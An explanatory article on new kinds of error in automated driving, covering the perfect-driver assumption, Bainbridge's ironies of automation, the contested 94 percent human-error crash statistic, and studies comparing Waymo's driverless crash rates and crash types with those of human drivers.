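# New kinds of error in automated driving, and the assumption of a perfect automated driver

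## What an error mode is, and what the perfect-driver assumption says

Driving automation uses sensors and software to do some or all of a driver's work: steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Some cars do this while their owner supervises, and others, mostly taxis, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Advocates have long argued for automation on safety grounds, because a computer does not drink, fall asleep or read messages. That is true, but the argument does not address what errors the computer makes instead, what errors people make around it, or whether anyone has planned for either.

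A driving error is an action or omission that departs from what the driver intended or what the situation required. The error rate is how often errors happen. People usually measure it in crashes per million miles, since most errors leave no trace unless the car hits something. An error mode is a recurring way in which a driver, a machine or the two together go wrong. The error rate and the error modes can change independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers in some city have 200 crashes over a certain distance, and automated cars have 60 over the same distance on the same streets.

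| Cause of the crash | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Driver drunk or asleep | 60 | 0 |
| Driver looking at a phone | 70 | 0 |
| Misjudging what another road user will do | 70 | 30 |
| Braking hard for a cloud of steam | 0 | 20 |
| Following an old map into roadworks | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 60 |

The crash rate in the second column is 70 percent lower, which anyone would prefer, but half of the crashes in that column come from two error modes that are absent from the first. Campaigns against drink-driving won't prevent these crashes, and an engineer who had studied only the human crash record would not have known to look for them. Equally, a startling new kind of crash is not evidence that the crash rate has gone up.

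Psychologists commonly sort human errors into four kinds, a scheme associated with James Reason. In a slip, the driver intends the right action but does something else, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. In a lapse, the driver forgets a step, such as switching on the headlights. In a mistake, the driver does what he meant to, but the plan was wrong, as when he pulls out into a gap that is too short. In a violation, the driver deliberately breaks a rule, for example by speeding.

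The scheme fits software poorly. The closest category is the mistake, since a program can correctly follow instructions that do not suit the road. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes artificial agents as "literal minded and disconnected from the world", whereas people are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. Other errors involve both the person and the machine. A mode error, which is one kind of error mode, is an action that would be right in one setting of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another.

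### Levels of automation, and who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may sound warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, but the human must keep watching and remains responsible. A Level 3 system drives by itself under set conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 system needs no human driver as long as its conditions hold. A Level 5 system has no such conditions and could drive wherever a competent person could.

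Supervised automation means Level 2, and driverless operation means Level 4. They differ in who has to notice when something goes wrong, though they can look the same to a bystander on a good stretch of road.

Every system below Level 5 has an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its designers intend it to drive in. The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over when the automation reaches its limit or fails. At Level 2 the fallback is the driver, who must be ready to take over at any moment, possibly without notice. At Level 3 it is still the driver, but the car gives a warning first. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance for the car industry by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable take-over. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers roughly 250 to 300 metres in that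 time. A Level 4 car must provide its own fallback by reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, preferably somewhere out of the way.

### Three forms of the assumption

The perfect-driver assumption is that an automated driver will not make errors of its own. Hardly anyone would defend it in those words. More often, it goes unstated in an argument or a plan. It appears in forecasts, designs and backups.

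The forecast is that removing human drivers will prevent most crashes, on the premise that human error causes most of them, usually put at 94 percent. Some people made a similar argument earlier about aviation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, reported that a breakdown in human performance was among the causes of about 70 or 75 percent of aviation mishaps, and complained that some people took this as a reason to eliminate the human element. In their view "human error" is a symptom, and the investigator's work is to find what in the design, the training or the organisation produced it. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to an older paper of the same name, recalls that managers, designers and regulators also called for removing human operators after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

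The number of crashes after automation equals the number before it, minus those the machine prevents, plus those it introduces. In the invented city, the machine prevents 170 of the 200 crashes (all 130 that involved drink, sleep or phones, and 40 of the misjudgements) and introduces 30, which leaves 200 − 170 + 30 = 60. The forecast leaves out the crashes that the machine introduces. It also tends to count every crash involving human error as one the machine will prevent, although the machine may misjudge a cyclist too.

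The design form of the assumption concerns everything around the automated driver. People may lay out streets, write emergency procedures, decide how many staff to keep on call and choose a car's controls as if the automation will work, even if nobody says that it will. For instance, a car that a police officer cannot move makes sense in a fleet that never stops in the wrong place. By contrast, followers of the Safe System approach to road safety design roads and set speeds so that expected errors do not kill people.

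In the backup form of the assumption, the machine will err, but the person supervising it is expected to be perfect. That person might be the car's owner, a test driver or someone watching remotely. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether research on human performance supports the expectation that an average driver can stay vigilant while a supervised system does most of the driving. They also describe how safety drivers, who sit in test cars to correct them, can become a weaker last defence as the car improves, even if they don't get bored. Safety drivers report the hazards they notice and engineers fix those, so the hazards that remain are increasingly the ones that safety drivers find hard to notice.

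The forecast is hard to reconcile with using human drivers as the backup. It assumes that people are too unreliable to drive, but the backup works only if they can reliably take over in situations the automated system can't handle.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) centres on that contradiction. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. The general irony she describes is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

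Two of Bainbridge's ironies count against the forecast. First, the designer who sees the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him is also human, and designers' errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Bainbridge had no figures for this, and people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret. Second, the designer leaves the operator with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often with little support, and the operator has lost the easier work that helped with the hard tasks.

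Her most useful observation for the design form is that a controller that compensates for a developing fault also hides it, so the trend may become visible only when it is too late to control. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Alarms help, but someone must then notice when an alarm has stopped working. A display that is ideal for normal operation can hide the start of abnormal operation, and an operator who has learned to depend on it may not have it in an emergency.

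Most of the paper is about the human operator who serves as backup. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator may lose the skill of manual control after months of monitoring. On taking over, such an operator overcorrects, then cannot tell whether the problem is in the process or the correction. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades without use too. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Someone who learns to drive in a car that mostly drives itself may likewise never acquire the skills of manual driving.

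An operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. A motorway driver who has been reading has only seconds to build that picture. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ greatly in complexity, but it shows what the backup form requires of the driver.

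Bainbridge also argued, from vigilance experiments, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, yet they want a person to check its decisions as it makes them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

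Experiments support the point about monitoring. Strauch cites one by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while watching an automatic one. The claim about lost skill is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) say that experimental proof is scarce in automation research, perhaps because a proper test would require one group to stop using the automation for a long time while another kept using it. They do describe a 1958 laboratory study in which volunteers learned to hold a model plane level and came back one to two years later. In the first 15 minutes, they performed worse than they had at the end of practice. Other research found that people retain this kind of continuous tracking rather well and forget step-by-step procedures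 sooner. De Winter and colleagues also point to studies in which automated driving improved drivers' awareness of the road when the drivers had a reason to stay attentive. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a claim about every driver on every trip, but the warning against relying on all drivers all the time still holds.

Bainbridge did not want people to go back to manual control either. Where a failure runs its course in seconds, she argued, a reliable automatic response is necessary however much it costs, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Where shutting down is simple and has only minor consequences, the plant should do it automatically. This is close to the case for driverless operation over supervised automation. But that case depends on stopping having only minor consequences, which is not true when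 a car stops across the exit of a fire station.

### The criticism of substitution

All three forms rest on an older idea about dividing work. In 1951 a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts published eleven statements on what humans do better than machines and what machines do better than humans. Read literally, the statements imply that a designer should give each task to whichever does it better. This assumes that a machine can take a person's place, "preserving the system though improving the results", a belief Woods calls the Substitution Myth. He objects on empirical grounds that expanding a machine's role changes what the people around it do, and that those people adapt, often in ways nobody intended. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* ("men are better at, machines are better at"; Dekker and Woods, 2002) makes the same point about lists like Fitts's. It argues that the real effects of automation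 are qualitative, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to change their skills and routines.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, say that substitution works when the parts do not interact and do not appreciably wear. A light bulb more or less meets these conditions, but a driver does not, because a driver interacts with pedestrians, cyclists, police officers and other drivers, who can each adjust to the replacement. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a poll in which human drivers expected to "bully" automated cars because they saw them as cautious and law-abiding. The person inside the car adjusts too. Woods states a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations and operators soon use any improvement to do more, or to do it faster. If he is right, drivers will use some of the safety margin that lane-keeping provides to answer messages.

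In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that it makes sense to automate a task if and only if the machine does it better. They add that Fitts and his colleagues hedged the list carefully, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and that the 1951 report had already identified problems that became known as the ironies of automation. De Winter and Dodou see the list as a deliberate simplification, and they think critics fault it for leaving out things that no simple theory could include.

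For driving, the forecast could be right even though the substitution criticism defeats its reasoning. Nobody can work out the effect of automation just by subtracting human errors, but the criticism doesn't measure how many errors automation adds. A machine that sees in every direction and never tires may change everyone's behaviour and cause crashes that no human driver would have had, yet still leave far fewer people hurt.

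## The claim that 94 percent of crashes are human error

The 94 percent figure behind the forecast comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For several years, the agency's web page about automated vehicles stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". State transport departments and trade bodies repeated the claim. The figure is based on a careful survey, but the investigators measured something much narrower than the agency's wording suggests.

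### What the investigators recorded

In 2005 Congress authorised NHTSA to carry out the survey because existing crash databases held little information about the moments before a crash, which engineers needed to judge new warning and stability systems. From July 2005 to December 2007 researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach crashes before anyone cleared the wreckage. They interviewed drivers and witnesses at the scene and collected data on at least 600 variables. The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), NHTSA's report to Congress, included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had been sent, police were still there when researchers arrived, and at least one light passenger vehicle needed towing. The final sample was about 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent 2,189,000 nationwide.

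The researchers treated each crash as a chain of events. The critical event was the one that made the crash imminent, such as a car running off the edge of the road. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one critical reason per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the environment. They listed everything else, such as rain, tiredness or worn tyres, separately as associated factors, without judging whether those factors had contributed.

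The 94 percent figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short statistical summary by Santokh Singh. Researchers had assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. Vehicles, the environment and "unknown" accounted for about 2 percent each. Singh warned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

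| Driver's critical reason | Examples | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly | 41% | 39% |
| Decision error | Too fast for conditions, misjudged gap, illegal manoeuvre | 33% | 31% |
| Performance error | Overcorrecting, poor steering control | 11% | 10% |
| Non-performance error | Mostly falling asleep | 7% | 7% |
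| Other | | 8% | 7% |
| Total | | 100% | 94% |

NHTSA published the third column, and the fourth follows from its estimated crash counts.

Researchers assigned each crash a single critical reason, and their choice could differ between similar crashes. In one worked example in the report to Congress, the driver of a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, felt the rear end slip, and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, which is less than a millimetre. The researcher assigned the critical reason to the driver, for going too fast in heavy rain. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) described a very similar crash from the same survey. A Toyota Camry with no tread on its rear tyres met standing water on a wet bend, spun, and hit a utility pole. This time the researcher assigned the critical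 reason to the tyres and listed speed as an associated factor. The first crash is therefore part of the 94 percent attributed to drivers, and the second is part of the 2 percent attributed to vehicles.

In another example, a driver turned left at night across the path of a car that she could not see properly because of headlight glare. The researcher recorded that she had misjudged the gap. But when a driver went through a stop sign that leaves and branches had completely covered, the researcher assigned the critical reason to the road, even though the driver had been thinking about an appointment. Researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so, as NHTSA acknowledged, they could easily have missed internal faults.

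The survey included minor crashes as well as serious ones. Singh (2008), in *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Data Book*, reports that 1.9 percent of the weighted crashes killed someone, 18.5 percent left someone with an incapacitating injury, and 21.3 percent injured nobody.

### How the figure became a forecast

Similar numbers had circulated long before 2015. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (Smith, 2013) collects sources for the claim that human error at least partly causes some ninety percent of crashes. Smith thought the claim was a good place to start a discussion of automation but not to end one, partly because "automation shifts some error from driver to designer". His most thorough source was the Tri-Level Study of 1979, which put driver error at 92.6 percent. *Accident Statistics on Driver Error* (Green) quotes David Shinar, one of the study's investigators,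 who complained that people cited it for the wrong reason. He said the investigators had identified cases where different behaviour would have prevented the accident, but had never claimed to show what caused it.

Officials nevertheless used the newer figure to argue for automated cars. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) gives several examples, including an annual report in which Ohio's office for new transport technology used the figure to justify autonomous vehicles. When NHTSA changed its design rules to allow for vehicles without manual controls, James Owens of the agency explained the change by saying that driver error caused "more than 90 percent of serious crashes", according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Modifying FMVSS for AVs*.

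In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, called NHTSA's continued use of the figure "dangerous". NHTSA replied that it would change the wording on its website. According to TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, she complained that the number relieves the Department of Transportation, and everybody else except drivers, of responsibility for safety. Her objection is to neglecting roads and vehicle design, and it doesn't show that automated cars would fail to prevent crashes.

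To get from the survey to a reduction of over 90 percent, someone has to accept five premises:

1. Driver error caused about 94 percent of crashes.
2. Without the driver's error, those crashes would not have happened.
3. An automated driver will not make the same errors.
4. Errors by people outside the automated cars will cause few crashes.
5. The automated driver will not cause crashes of its own.

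The last of these is the perfect-driver assumption, and the third is a weaker version of it. Even without these assumptions, the argument has problems with causation.

### Does the driver's error explain the crash?

*Automated driving* (Noy, Shinar and Horrey, 2018) challenges widely held assumptions about the safety benefits of automation. It also revisits the 94 percent figure, which an earlier study by Shinar had helped to make famous. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD, drew heavily on the paper's arguments in *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018). Investigators tend to infer human error when they find no mechanical or road defect, except where a driver was impaired or a phone recorded the time of use. Their methods also vary, and estimates of the share of crashes that involve fatigue range from under 5 percent to nearly 40 percent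 as a result. When a confusing junction or dashboard display leads a driver into a mistake, investigators often record the mistake but not the design.

These arguments suggest that 94 percent is too high, but they probably don't show that the true figure is low. The Forum also cites a large US study that used instrumented cars to record what drivers did in more than 1,000 crashes, and found that human error contributed to nearly 90 percent of them. That method does not depend on roadside interviews with shaken drivers.

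The forecaster can also reply that preventing a crash only requires breaking one link in the chain. If the driver facing the headlight glare had waited, she would not have crashed, whoever was responsible for the glare. An automated car could also prevent some of the crashes that researchers assigned to the road. A good stored map, for example, might include the stop sign behind the leaves. So "the critical reason is not the cause" is a correct objection to NHTSA's sentence, but it does little to weaken the forecast. The survey did not measure how many crashes a different driver would have avoided, and that share could be lower or higher than 94 percent.

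According to the Forum, Noy and colleagues argue that some crashes would have happened even if the driver had made no error, because other factors were involved. *Crash Trifecta*, a study of how crashes develop, describes crashes as typically combining an unsafe manoeuvre such as tailgating, a moment of inattention, and something unexpected in traffic. An automated car that never looks away but follows as closely as the human did removes only one of these three factors. Whether that is enough to prevent the crash depends on how quickly the car brakes and how much room it has.

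Automating cars will not stop pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from making errors. Human drivers will also keep making them for as long as they share the road with automated cars.

A survey from 2005–07 provides no evidence about crashes that automated drivers cause, because all the drivers in it were human. Koopman (2023), who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* to expect computer drivers to make mistakes. He said the question was how many they would make and how severe. He also pointed out that average US drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, even with drunk and distracted drivers included. The 94 percent is a share of crashes and doesn't measure how often people crash. If every driver in the country became ten times safer, human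 error could still account for 94 percent of the remaining crashes, and an automated car would have a much harder time improving on human drivers.

The Forum concluded that claims that automation will cut road deaths by more than 90 percent are "untested". It also concluded that automation will probably reduce casualties but will not eliminate crashes.

### A third of crashes, or nearly three quarters

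The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, tested the premise that an automated driver will not repeat human errors. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) returned to the NHTSA survey. They identified every driver-related factor that contributed to each crash, rather than only the single critical reason, and sorted these factors into five categories.

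| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other category | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, or what another road user will do | 17% |

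They then supposed that automated cars see better than people and cannot be drunk, ill or asleep, but otherwise choose and act as people do. Such cars would avoid the crashes in the first two rows, 33 percent of the total. The perception category includes only crashes with no other kind of driver error, so if a driver was looking at a phone and also speeding, Mueller and colleagues did not assume that better eyesight would have prevented the crash. The bottom three rows describe crashes that could remain, and they add up to more than 67 percent because one crash can have several factors. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) later divided the remaining 67 percent into 61 percent for poor driving decisions in a broad sense, 4 percent unknown and 2 percent vehicle failure.

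Even the estimate of one third rests on two favourable assumptions. IIHS assumed that every vehicle on the road drives itself. It also said, when announcing the results in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), that avoiding those crashes would take "sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never malfunctioned".

The estimate may be too low in another respect. The survey left out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when an unusually large share of drivers are drunk or sleepy, and few of the crashes it covered were fatal. The Forum cites federal figures in which impairment was a factor in 41 percent of fatal US crashes, compared with 10 percent for incapacitation in the IIHS sample. A driver that is always sober might therefore prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

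Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, replied on the day IIHS announced the study. PAVE (2020) objected that automated cars can do more than see well and stay sober, because their makers can program them never to speed or break traffic laws. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*, PAVE wrote that assuming otherwise was like saying that a marble "won’t roll very far if it's not round". By PAVE's count, speeding and breaking traffic laws accounted for 38 percent of crashes, presumably the 23 percent that involved speeding plus the 15 percent with illegal manoeuvres. Adding this to the 34 percent then in the press (the published paper has 33) gives 72 percent.

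Much of the dispute is about who decides how the car drives. Mueller and colleagues treated speeding as a preference of the person in the car that a company selling rides or vehicles might be tempted to satisfy. Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports PAVE's answer that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed. PAVE has a good point here. Mueller and colleagues described what would happen if designers copied human choices, and headlines presented this as a prediction that designers would copy them.

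The 72 percent figure also has weaknesses. Mueller lists the four most common planning errors at 23, 15, 3 and 3 percent. These add up to 44 percent, but only 41 percent of crashes had any planning error among the crashes that could remain, so some crashes appear more than once. Adding speeding to illegal manoeuvres may therefore count the same crash twice. A speeding driver may also have misjudged a gap or steered badly, and driving at the legal speed would not necessarily have prevented that crash.

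Obeying the speed limit is also a lower standard than driving at a safe speed. The Camry with the bald tyres was travelling near the limit when it hit the water, and the researcher still listed it as going too fast for the conditions. IIHS's definition of planning errors includes driving too fast for the road conditions. To avoid those crashes, a car must judge what speed is safe on a wet bend as well as obey the limit. PAVE's 72 percent depends on the car judging this correctly and, like the IIHS estimate, on its seeing perfectly.

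According to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020), the industry said that its cars could avoid errors such as botched evasive manoeuvres as well as obey traffic laws. If so, the share of crashes prevented could exceed 72 percent. Nobody could settle that from old crash files, and PAVE itself said that "we can only guess" at the technology's ultimate impact. Both estimates are shares of human crashes removed, and neither includes crashes that automation adds.

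### Putting the new crashes back in

With a share removed in place of a count, the sum for the invented city becomes, for the same amount of driving:

crashes after automation = human crashes × (1 − share removed) + new crashes

The table starts from 100 human crashes and uses the three shares that people have proposed. The columns with 10 and 40 new crashes are only illustrations.

| Share removed | Old crashes left | Total with 10 new crashes | Total with 40 new crashes | New crashes at which the gain vanishes |
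|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6 | 16 | 46 | 94 |
| 72% | 28 | 38 | 68 | 72 |
| 34% | 66 | 76 | 106 | 34 |

Automation has no net benefit when it adds as many crashes as it removes, so the last column repeats the first. If it removes 34 of every 100 crashes and adds 40, the roads become more dangerous. If it removes 72 and adds 40, crashes still fall by about a third, which would be a great improvement by the standards of road safety.

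A 90 percent reduction is far more demanding, because it allows only 10 crashes in total. Even if automation prevented all 94 crashes attributed to human error, 6 would remain, so the automated cars could cause no more than 4 of their own. If they prevented only 72, 28 would remain, and a 90 percent reduction would be impossible even with no new crashes. Automated cars could therefore make many errors of their own and still reduce crashes, but not by the 90 percent that is popularly promised.

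The formula counts every crash equally. New crashes might be mostly low-speed bumps, or they might be rare and deadly, so the calculation is worth repeating for deaths and for serious injuries, with a different share removed each time. The formula also holds the distance travelled constant. If driverless rides are cheap and people travel further, the number of crashes will fall by less than the crash rate per mile.

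We can't tell from a crash rate alone how many crashes automation has removed and how many it has added. IIHS has since found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026). That reduction would bring the 100 crashes here down to 32. A fleet could reach 32 by removing 72 crashes and adding 4 new ones, or by removing 94 and adding 26. The second fleet would have over six times as many crashes of a new kind, but its engineers would have to look at the individual crashes to find that out.

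## How the crashes of driverless cars differ from those of human drivers

IIHS researchers examined the crash reports one by one to arrive at the 68 percent figure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

The crash data come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A company that operates vehicles with automation above Level 1 on public roads must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects. In January 2026, for example, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering about 3,000 vehicles.

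The reports are much less suited to comparing crash rates. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report such scrapes to the police, and they leave more than half of all crashes, and about a third of those that injure someone, unreported.

### Would a reasonable person have reported it?

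Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or they didn't consider it a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes if an airbag went off, and probably no if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

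They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and counted both groups as reportable. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo reported almost exactly 50 million driverless miles over the period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent for the reduction.

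The comparison depends heavily on which incidents the researchers coded as reportable. Before applying that test, they had 372 incidents for Waymo's driverless cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which would make the cars look far worse than human drivers. They counted 64 of these as reportable, and Waymo would match the human rate only if the true number were about 203. They also checked their coding against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the "no" cases. Counting 16 percent of Waymo's "no" cases as reportable too would raise its rate to roughly 2.3 per million miles, still more than 40 percent below the human rate.

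### Differences by type and by city

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
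| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −77% | −88% to −55% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
| Involves a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
| Involves a bicyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | +19% | −62% to +269% |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

The table leaves out some types, and its rows can overlap. The rear-end figures cover crashes between two vehicles.

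Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle ahead or crashed on their own, which are the crashes a driver can do most to avoid by paying attention and keeping a sensible distance. Their advantage over human drivers was smaller when another vehicle hit them from behind, and the interval for that difference just reaches zero, so there may be no true difference. This is roughly the pattern to expect if automation removes the car's own errors but not everyone else's.

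The bicyclist row shows very little, because it is based on only three crashes and the interval runs from a large improvement to a rate nearly four times that of human drivers. Companies also had to report any contact with a cyclist, however slight, whereas people often don't report minor contact to the police.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. With one fewer crash, the Austin rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate.

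The San Francisco result is more puzzling, since 25 crashes are enough to take seriously. Part of the explanation may be that the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where the streets are busier. Police around San Francisco may also record fewer minor crashes. Injury crashes made up more than half of the recorded human crashes there, compared with less than a third in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76 percent lower than the human rate, much closer to its results elsewhere.

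### Comparing crashes without mileage

Waymo is the only operator in the federal data that publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers. If one type makes up 10 percent of human drivers' crashes and 3 percent of automated cars' crashes, the two groups crash differently, however far each has driven. This method allowed the study to include every company that files reports. A large language model sorted the written accounts of crashes into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes, and the comparison with human drivers covered 2021 to 2024.

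Two differences held up under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is more secure because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, so correcting its errors makes the difference larger. The federal data do not show directly how well the model recognised turns across a path. It would have had to miss more than half of them to produce the gap by itself, but one of Jang's checks that did not use the model's coding could not rule out equal shares.

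For rear-end crashes, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which gets a stand-in for mileage out of the crashes themselves:

1. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one driver runs into another who happens to be in front.
2. Assume that who happens to be in front is a matter of chance. A group of cars that drives twice as far will then have other vehicles run into it about twice as often.
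3. The number of times that others run into the group can therefore take the place of its mileage.
4. Divide the number of times the group's cars run into someone else by that number.

In rear-end crashes, human drivers as a whole run into another vehicle as often as another vehicle runs into them, a ratio of 1, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. For the automated cars the ratio was 0.121 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash in which they ran into another vehicle for every eight in which another vehicle ran into them.

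The ratio of crashes into a vehicle ahead to crashes from behind is a weak measure if being hit from behind is not a matter of chance, as it assumes. If automated cars brake abruptly, other drivers will run into them more often per mile, and the ratio will fall even if the cars are no better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. Jang saw no sign of this, since automated cars were not unusually likely to be stationary when hit from behind. This is a weak test, because a car can brake sharply and still be moving when the next one hits it. The mileage-based figures are better evidence. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars less often per mile than into human-driven ones, or at worst about equally often, which makes a serious braking problem unlikely. Waymo's two crashes into a vehicle ahead and 13 from behind also give a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's.

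The mix of crash types does not show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers, or whether any particular type has become more common. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's cars were hit from behind by another vehicle less often per mile than cars driven by people. These crashes made up a larger share of Waymo's total, 20 percent compared with 11 percent for human drivers, only because other types fell further.

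### Stationary when hit

Jang also found that automated cars are often stationary at impact in types of crashes where human-driven cars seldom are. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. When one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 percent.

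A car might be stationary when it is hit because it reacted well. In Atlanta in October 2026, a fast-moving car hit an SUV at an intersection, struck a wall, and continued into a Waymo's lane. According to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the Waymo had slowed to a stop to yield before the car hit it.

A car might also have stopped in a bad place. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of a car that began a lane change between two vehicles and stopped partly in a bike lane and partly in a right-turn lane. When the light turned green, the Waymo stayed still, and a pickup truck going straight hit its front left side. The data record both Waymos as stationary vehicles that someone else drove into, but the second case looks more like an error mode of the automated car, because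 it stopped mid-manoeuvre in other people's way.

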